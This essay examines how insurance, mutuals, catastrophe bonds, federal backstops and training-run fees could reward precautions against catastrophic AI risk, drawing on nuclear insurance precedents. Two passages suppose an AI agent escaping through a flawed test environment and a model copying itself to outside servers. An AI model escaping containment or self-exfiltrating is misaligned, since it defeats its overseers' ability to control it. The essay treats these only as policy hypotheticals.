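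When customers worry about the AI itself, the largest companies can promise to cover losses themselves instead of relying on an insurer. In an opinion article, Trout and colleagues cite Microsoft's late 2023 announcement that it would cover business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months, competitors including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises. Customers can accept Microsoft's promise because they know the company has the money to keep it.

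A startup with $3 million in the bank can't credibly promise to pay a $5 million claim, so it buys insurance. Suppose a hospital group offers the startup a contract worth $300,000 a year in profit but requires proof of $5 million in cover. The policy costs $50,000, and the insurer sells it only to companies with a certificate that costs $100,000 a year. The startup pays $150,000 for both and comes out $150,000 ahead. A 25% discount on the policy would have saved it $12,500, far less than the certificate costs.

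Anthropic seems able to win customers with little more than the usual insurance policies. According to Khaleej Times, it had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year on September 30, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. It won them while insurers were unwilling to sell it enough cover for a catastrophe. Some cautious businesses may have stayed away, however, and only nineteen more customers paying $100,000 a year would bring in as much money as the discount on the smaller policy would save.

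Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Insurance might make these businesses adopt AI faster. But a business such as a bank that worries about its own losses can buy its own policy, and it may not care how much coverage its model's developer has.

The effect on investors is harder to judge, because insurance could be worth a lot to them without that value being visible. Rune Kvist of AIUC told the Wall Street Journal that the planned share listings were drawing attention to "gaps in the insurance and other safety nets", according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic disclosed those gaps in its prospectus and still sold its shares for $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) mentions reports that investors wanted nearly seven times as many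 shares as were on offer.

Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before the sale, first after a company briefing on its finances and again after technology shares fell, according to The Paypers. That account doesn't mention insurance, but better cover might have raised the price. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), so each extra 1% on the price would have brought in nearly $800 million. That would have been a one-off gain, but it exceeds one year's discount on the larger policy.

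Directors' and officers' insurance protects the personal wealth of the people who decide whether to adopt a standard. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, calls it essential for AI companies. An executive who doesn't care about a $2 million discount for the company might still worry about being sued without insurance.

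David Sacks's suggestion that insurers could deny this cover over an internally reported safety issue relies on that worry. Under the White House accord he was discussing, developers are asked to set up internal teams that monitor their progress, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Suppose one of these teams tells executives in March that a test environment has a flaw that could let an agent escape, and they do nothing. In June an agent escapes, the share price halves and shareholders sue the executives. If the insurer can refuse to pay because the executives knew in March, they have a personal reason to fix the flaw then.

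So far this is only an idea from a social media post. The threat of losing insurance is also weaker at a rich company, which can usually pay its executives' legal costs itself. The loss would hurt executives most if the company went bankrupt or the law didn't let it reimburse them.

The threat could even discourage developers from adopting a standard. Halbreich discusses how statements a company makes about its governance when applying for a policy can become warranties that the insurer later uses to deny a claim. A developer that promises outside tests every three months and misses one could end up worse protected than a developer that promised nothing. A standard would be more attractive to directors if the policy kept them covered after an honest and minor lapse.

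### Developers that refuse

A developer that dislikes the standard can insure itself, look for a less demanding insurer, or go without coverage instead of paying the higher premium for not adopting it.

Trout expects large AI companies to insure themselves through captives if outside cover for catastrophes stays scarce or expensive. This would leave smaller competitors either exposed or paying exorbitant premiums.

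A less demanding insurer could be an even bigger problem, because the reward for meeting a standard is only the gap between the strict insurer's discounted price and the best price available without the standard. Suppose the strict insurer charges $2 billion, or $1.5 billion with the standard, and a rival charges $1.6 billion without requiring it. The strict insurer's discount is $500 million, but adopting the standard saves the developer only $100 million compared with using the rival. The developer will therefore adopt the standard only if its net cost is less than $100 million.

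The rival might do this on purpose. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data on losses. Cyber insurers have also cut prices when competition was strong. An insurer that attracts careless customers should eventually lose money on claims, but that could take a long time when disasters are rare. If a developer has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, its insurer has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim.

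Brokers would help customers find other insurers. Marsh already plans to advise clients to switch if an insurer excludes AI from their policies, and it could do the same if an insurer's safety conditions were too burdensome.

A developer can switch insurers more easily when its policy is small. A broker could assemble a $300 million policy from a dozen insurers that each risk $25 million, and replace any whose requirements were too strict. A $20 billion policy would need nearly every insurer willing to take the risk, so the developer couldn't simply drop the strict ones. But the insurers would all have to keep to the same standard, and any of them could be tempted to relax it for a larger share of the premium.

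Some developers may prefer no cover, and they could be the ones that most need an insurer's supervision. Trout describes a version of the "winner's curse", in which the company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger the most. Overconfident founders buy less insurance than they should because they don't expect to use it.

The developers that sign up may already be safe. Trout reports that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they are more worried. Suppose three of five developers already meet the standard and each have a 1% chance of a disaster per year, while the other two each have a 4% chance. If only the three safe ones join, the insurer can truthfully say that its customers are a quarter as likely as the others to have a disaster, but the industry can still expect 0.11 disasters a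 year, as before. If one of the riskier developers joined and became as safe as the first three, that figure would fall to 0.08.

The insurer should look at what its customers changed to qualify. One developer that hired 50 testers and rebuilt its test environment after seeing the discount is much better evidence that the discount changes behavior than three that sent in documents they already had.

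Careful developers have a reason to want others to adopt the standard too. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. A discount on Anthropic's insurance gives a rival no reason to adopt the standard if that rival doesn't want the coverage.

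The policy would put pressure on that rival only if the rival needed it and couldn't get it elsewhere without meeting the standard. Customers and lenders could help create that need by refusing to accept a captive insurer or a developer's own promise. Trout recounts that when terrorism insurance became scarce after the September 11 attacks, major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required it. If lenders charged AI developers without certified outside cover an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest, a developer with $50 billion of debt would pay $125 million more a year, however rich it was and however cheap the alternatives. Lenders show no sign of asking for this yet.

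US nuclear plant owners set up a mutual insurer after the Three Mile Island accident. To hold a policy with it, a company must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its plants. The insurer uses those inspections to set premiums.

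## How could coverage reward precautions against catastrophes?

That mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), pays to clean up and repair a plant after an accident. Separate insurance pays the neighbours under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to limit what utilities and their suppliers could owe. Some proposals for AI borrow from both arrangements because nuclear plants, like AI, posed more risk than private insurers would take.

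### Who pays after a reactor accident

The amounts below are for 2025 and come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers | First $500 million per site |
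| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Suppose an accident at one plant does $3.5 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers would pay $500 million. The reactor owners would split the other $3 billion, at about $32 million per reactor, and the owner of the failed reactor would pay the same as everyone else. The Act limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the owners would pay over two years. If a disaster used up the whole layer, they would pay over almost seven years.

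A plant's owner is liable even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, and the owner loses most of its legal defences after a severe release. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was careless.

No US accident has reached the second layer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damages. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the owners' liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would stop at $47.8 billion.

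Private insurers alone never came close to covering such a loss. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*, the first policies had limits of $60 million. That is roughly $690 million in 2025 prices, more than today's $500 million limit. The system grew because reactor owners agreed to pay for one another's accidents.

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident. Trout replies that if the cap is well above what a company owns and the company must insure up to it, victims can collect more than they would from a bankrupt company.

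This is a good reply for a small laboratory. But Anthropic has had more than $200 billion to draw on, so a $16 billion cap would cut what it could lose by over 90%. To preserve its incentives, a cap would have to be far higher than any insurer could cover.

### What a safety grade is worth

The Price-Anderson layers do little to reward safer plants. The private premium averages about $1.1 million a year for a single-reactor site, and careful and careless owners make the same payments after an accident. NEIL is a closer precedent for rewarding safety.

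After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring nuclear plant owners to carry insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only NEIL sells this insurance, and only to members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is officially voluntary, but an owner that left INPO would have trouble meeting the requirement.

INPO's inspectors grade each plant from one to five. Insurers use INPO's best practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Neither Camacho nor Trout gives a scale that converts a grade into dollars, so the size of the reward is unclear.

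A bad grade could also cost an owner more after someone else's accident. If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. If a poor grade raises a plant's premium, it also raises the most the owner could owe. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL has never needed to make such a demand and tries to keep enough money to cover two of the largest losses it insures.

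There is decent evidence that INPO made plants safer. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) cites research showing that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island, and fell most at plants where it had been highest. US reactors produced less than half their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% by 2010.

INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. Each year its president showed the assembled chief executives everyone's grades. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, managers resisted INPO's criticism through several evaluations. INPO then formed an industry panel, which was so critical that the company's board pushed out its top managers.

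But Taylor and Wolak also credit tighter government oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and electricity pricing that rewarded plants for running reliably. They don't list insurance premiums as a cause. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, roughly nine times the average liability premium for a single-reactor site, so owners would have wanted reliable plants even without a premium discount. NEIL's main contribution may have been to make it hard for owners to leave INPO.

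AI developers would have weaker reasons to cooperate than nuclear utilities. A reactor accident wrecks the owner's own plant, while an escaped model might leave the developer's data centres untouched. Utilities also had little to gain from taking risks when regulators set their prices. Taylor and Wolak worry that this changed once plants began selling into open markets, where a megawatt-hour that costs $15 to produce can briefly sell for $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant makes almost $3 million an hour by staying open, even if its safety staff object. A developer about to release a new model is similarly tempted to go ahead.

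The nuclear record also supports the objection that private oversight can displace regulation. The NRC's chair has defended a plan to reduce inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Trout says insurance should support regulation rather than replace it. Congress would have to write that into an AI law, for example by requiring government tests even for developers that insurers rate highly.

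### A mutual owned by five developers

The main proposals for AI differ in who would judge the danger and who would pay.

| Design | Who estimates the risk | Who pays after a disaster | What lowers a developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mutual | The mutual's inspectors | All the members | A better inspection result |
| Compulsory commercial cover | Competing insurers and their experts | Insurers, up to the limit | A precaution the insurer can verify |
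| Catastrophe bond | A modelling firm and investors | Investors | Evidence that a payout is less likely |
| Federal backstop | Insurers, for their own share | Insurers, then taxpayers | Precautions that reduce the insurers' share |
| Government fee | Surveyed experts | The government | A smaller training run, or research that lowers the experts' estimates |

Trout favours the mutual. He would require insurance only for "Critical AI Occurrences", his term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involve critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary insurers would still handle routine claims over bad advice.

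The developer alone would be liable for these events, even if it had been careful. A hospital that used the model wouldn't have to pay its neighbours' claims, and its insurer wouldn't have to set money aside for them. A captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, wouldn't satisfy the requirement.

Suppose five developers own a mutual insurer and split every loss equally. Each has a 2% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. If developer A causes such a loss, each of the five pays $2 billion. On average, each developer pays $200 million a year, and the chance that at least one of them causes a loss in any given year is nearly 10%.

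Now suppose A could halve its risk with a $60 million monitoring system. This would prevent $100 million of expected losses a year, so A would buy the system if it were uninsured. As a member of the mutual, A would save only $20 million, while the other four members would save $80 million. Membership therefore gives A less reason to be careful, but it also gives four well-informed competitors a reason to watch A.

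The four could make the system a condition of membership, or the mutual could charge each member for its own risk. If A's premium were $200 million a year without the system and $100 million with it, A would spend $60 million to save $100 million. If the mutual also limited later demands to ten times the premium, as NEIL does, the system would lower the most that A could owe after a disaster, from $2 billion to $1 billion.

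The members would be less strict about precautions that cost all of them money. Suppose the mutual's engineers propose having outsiders spend a month attacking every new model before release. The rule would halve everyone's risk and save each member an average of $100 million a year, but all five would vote against it because each would lose $150 million in profit.

That might be reasonable if a disaster did only $10 billion of harm. But if it did $30 billion of harm and the members' liability was capped at $10 billion, the rule would prevent $300 million of expected harm per developer, twice its cost, yet the members would still vote against it.

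Members might also go easy on one another because the executive judging A this year could be asking A for leniency next year. Expelling A would be awkward too, because if the law required coverage and nobody else sold it, expulsion would shut A down, and the other four members would each have to pay $2.5 billion for the next disaster instead of $2 billion.

INPO originally sent its reports on each plant to the whole industry, and the writers softened them because chief executives were nervous about how they would look. INPO became more candid once it sent each report only to the plant's owner. An AI mutual might need similar secrecy, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether it was too lenient. It could compromise by giving the full reports to a government regulator.

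The members could also be too harsh on newcomers. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, says that large utilities control INPO and aren't inclined to welcome new competition. Five AI companies could likewise write a standard that requires a testing department of 200 people, which they already have and a startup can't afford.

Trout expects insurers that pool their money to lobby for stricter safety rules, since they would all gain from fewer disasters. That is plausible for ordinary insurers, but when developers own the insurer, its lobbyists work for the companies the rules would restrict. They might support better containment, which is fairly cheap, and oppose anything that delays a release. Independent directors could help, although INPO's founders considered and rejected an outside board because they thought the industry wouldn't accept its authority.

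The mutual would also need to know that its members could pay. NEIL's members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, according to Captive International. Anthropic's bonds are one notch below investment grade, so it would have to put up collateral under a similar rule. Such a rule would be sensible because a serious AI accident could reduce all five developers' revenue just as the mutual asked them for $2 billion each.

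### Compulsory cover from competing insurers

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and have insurers hire the experts who assess the developers. An insurer has no reason to be lenient with a developer in the hope of leniency in return. A developer that improved its containment could show the evidence to several insurers and take the best offer.

A developer could switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions, so the law would also need to set minimum standards for insurers, such as what they must inspect and how much capital they must hold. Without a capital requirement, a weak insurer could collect premiums for years and collapse after the first disaster.

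An insurance mandate would reach the overconfident developers that don't buy cover voluntarily. It would also let insurers stop a developer from operating. If Congress required $50 billion of cover and the market could supply only $20 billion, the mandate would ban frontier AI development, perhaps without Congress intending it. A lower requirement would avoid the ban but leave the largest losses uninsured.

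Weil would address those losses by awarding punitive damages for smaller, related accidents. Trout supports strong liability but doubts this part of the plan. Courts would have to guess how closely a smaller accident was related to a larger danger, and the unpredictable penalty might lead a developer to invest in better lawyers instead of better safeguards.

### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

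Whoever sells the coverage has to price disasters with almost no past losses to learn from. Even the roughly 4,500 reactor-years that US nuclear reactors have run since Three Mile Island without another serious accident show only that the yearly risk for each reactor is probably below about 1 in 1,500. Five AI developers with ten years each without a disaster would show only that each developer's yearly risk was probably below about 6%.

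Nuclear insurers set prices anyway, using their engineers' estimates of how an accident could unfold and how likely each step was. One of the actuaries' rating plans for nuclear property cover gave the record of very large losses at most half the weight of a full record, and no weight if the insurers had collected little in premiums.

American Nuclear Insurers' predecessor held part of its premiums in reserve and later began refunding that money. A cautious AI insurer could similarly charge $100 million, hold $70 million of it in reserve, and return the $70 million after ten years without a loss. This would make a high initial premium easier to accept. But if the refund depended on the whole industry's record, a careful developer would get no more back than a careless one.

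After the September 11 attacks, modelling companies asked former intelligence and security officials to estimate the chances of different kinds of terrorist attack. Insurers used those estimates to sell terrorism cover again, with government backing. The United States hasn't had another attack on that scale, so nobody knows whether the prices were right.

The club that runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years for insurance that covered pandemics. It collected about $141 million when COVID-19 cancelled the 2020 tournament. The yearly premium was about 1.4% of the payout, so an underwriter had treated a pandemic as a real possibility well before 2020. Many other insurers had to argue in court over closures that their policies did not clearly mention.

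These cases suggest that insurers can price a rare danger if they name it in the policy and limit how much they could lose. The cases don't show that the prices are accurate, but an insurer can still offer a worthwhile discount if it knows how much a precaution reduces the risk.

### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also buy cover from investors. Suppose it wants $500 million of cover. Investors put that amount into a separate company, which issues them three-year bonds and keeps the money in US Treasury bills. The developer pays the company a premium of 6%, or $30 million a year. If the bills pay 4%, the investors earn 10% a year in total.

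If there is no catastrophe, the investors get their $500 million back after three years. If a catastrophe meets the contract's conditions, the company pays the $500 million to victims and the investors lose it. Victims don't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt, because the money is already there.

Investors who see a 2% chance of a payout each year expect to lose $10 million a year, and they want extra for taking the risk. If they always ask for three times the expected loss, the premium is $30 million. If outside tests then persuade them that the chance is only 1%, the premium falls to $15 million. The developer would get that saving when it next issued bonds. In the meantime, a sharp fall in the trading price of its existing bonds would be a public warning.

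The event that releases the money, called the trigger, is hard to define. If payment depended on court judgments, victims could wait years. A trigger based on measurements is faster but can fail to release money in a disaster. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that were supposed to send money to poor countries during an epidemic. They paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

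An AI bond might pay out when a government body confirms that a model copied itself to outside servers and caused $1 billion of damage. But a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would not trigger this bond, so it would not reward the developer for preventing one.

Investors also can't supervise a developer as an insurer can. Hundreds of them might own the bonds, and few would know how to inspect a test environment, so most would rely on the same modelling firm. Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane in Florida doesn't make the stock market fall. An AI disaster might well do so, and they would want a higher return as a result. Bonds therefore seem better for adding money to a mutual or an insurer that already inspects developers than for replacing it.

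### A federal backstop

When the Price-Anderson Act began, the federal government promised up to $500 million above reactor owners' private insurance. The owners gradually took over that layer after 1975. A government could similarly support AI insurance until developers and insurers had enough money to do without its help.

The government's terrorism insurance programme, by contrast, makes cover available but doesn't reward a building owner for reducing the government's share of the risk. Under terms Congress set in 2019, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and after a large attack the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The government charges nothing in advance and may recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business policies.

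Suppose insurers cover the first $20 billion of an AI disaster and the government covers the next $80 billion for free. If a developer cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, insurers' expected payouts fall by $100 million a year, so they can offer a discount of about that size. Taxpayers' expected payouts fall by $400 million a year, but the developer gets nothing for that.

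Developers may already expect a government bailout, which weakens the objection that a backstop would create that expectation. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a critical industry collapse. If taxpayers will pay anyway, it is better to charge developers beforehand.

But the charge has to depend on safety. The government used to charge nuclear plants for its protection at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. As Trout points out, an owner could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant. Better training or a spare cooling pump didn't reduce it.

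A temporary backstop may also become permanent. Congress has extended the NRC's authority to protect new reactors five times, most recently through 2065, and the industry still considers the liability limits essential to building them. AI developers would have the same reason to ask for an extension.

### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's government scheme, any developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, meant to reflect the run's danger. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely those disasters were for models trained with different amounts of computing power. If the experts thought a run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee for that danger would be $100 million.

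The experts would include the developers themselves, who know the most but want a low fee. Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose respondents predict that 20% will call the risk high, but 35% do. Answering "high" then scores about 0.56, and answering "low" scores about −0.21. The method relies on people tending to expect more agreement with their own opinion than others expect. Someone who thinks the risk is high should therefore expect that answer to be more common than predicted, and will earn the most by answering honestly.

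A developer might still lie if a lower estimate would save it $50 million in fees. Trout suggests much larger payments for honest answers, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded. He accepts that the method needs more testing. Even if it works, it only gets people to say what they believe, and honest experts can all be wrong.

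A fee that depends only on computing power also doesn't reward better containment, because two developers planning equally large runs pay the same even if one has much safer facilities. Trout's own complaint about nuclear fees is similar. The survey could cover each developer separately, but the experts would then need to know what went on inside each company, so the scheme would need inspectors after all.

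The fee would more directly reward research that makes everyone's models safer. Trout would spend some of the revenue on this research through a formula called quadratic financing. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that received $5 million from one developer would get just that amount, but if five developers gave $1 million each, it would get $25 million, with the government supplying the extra $20 million. This favours research that many developers find useful, though five companies could easily agree to support one another's favourite projects.

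The scheme's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay after a disaster. Insurance can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and Trout notes that governments couldn't pay for one either. A fee charged before training gives the developer a reason to reduce the danger while it still can.

But the fee would be extremely sensitive to the experts' guesses. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules. At that rate, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. A 1 in a million chance of losing them would mean a fee of $4.4 billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would mean $44 billion, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue. It would be hard to distinguish those two probabilities with a survey. If the experts put the chance at 1%, the fee would be $44 trillion, which no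 developer could pay, so it would effectively prohibit the training run.
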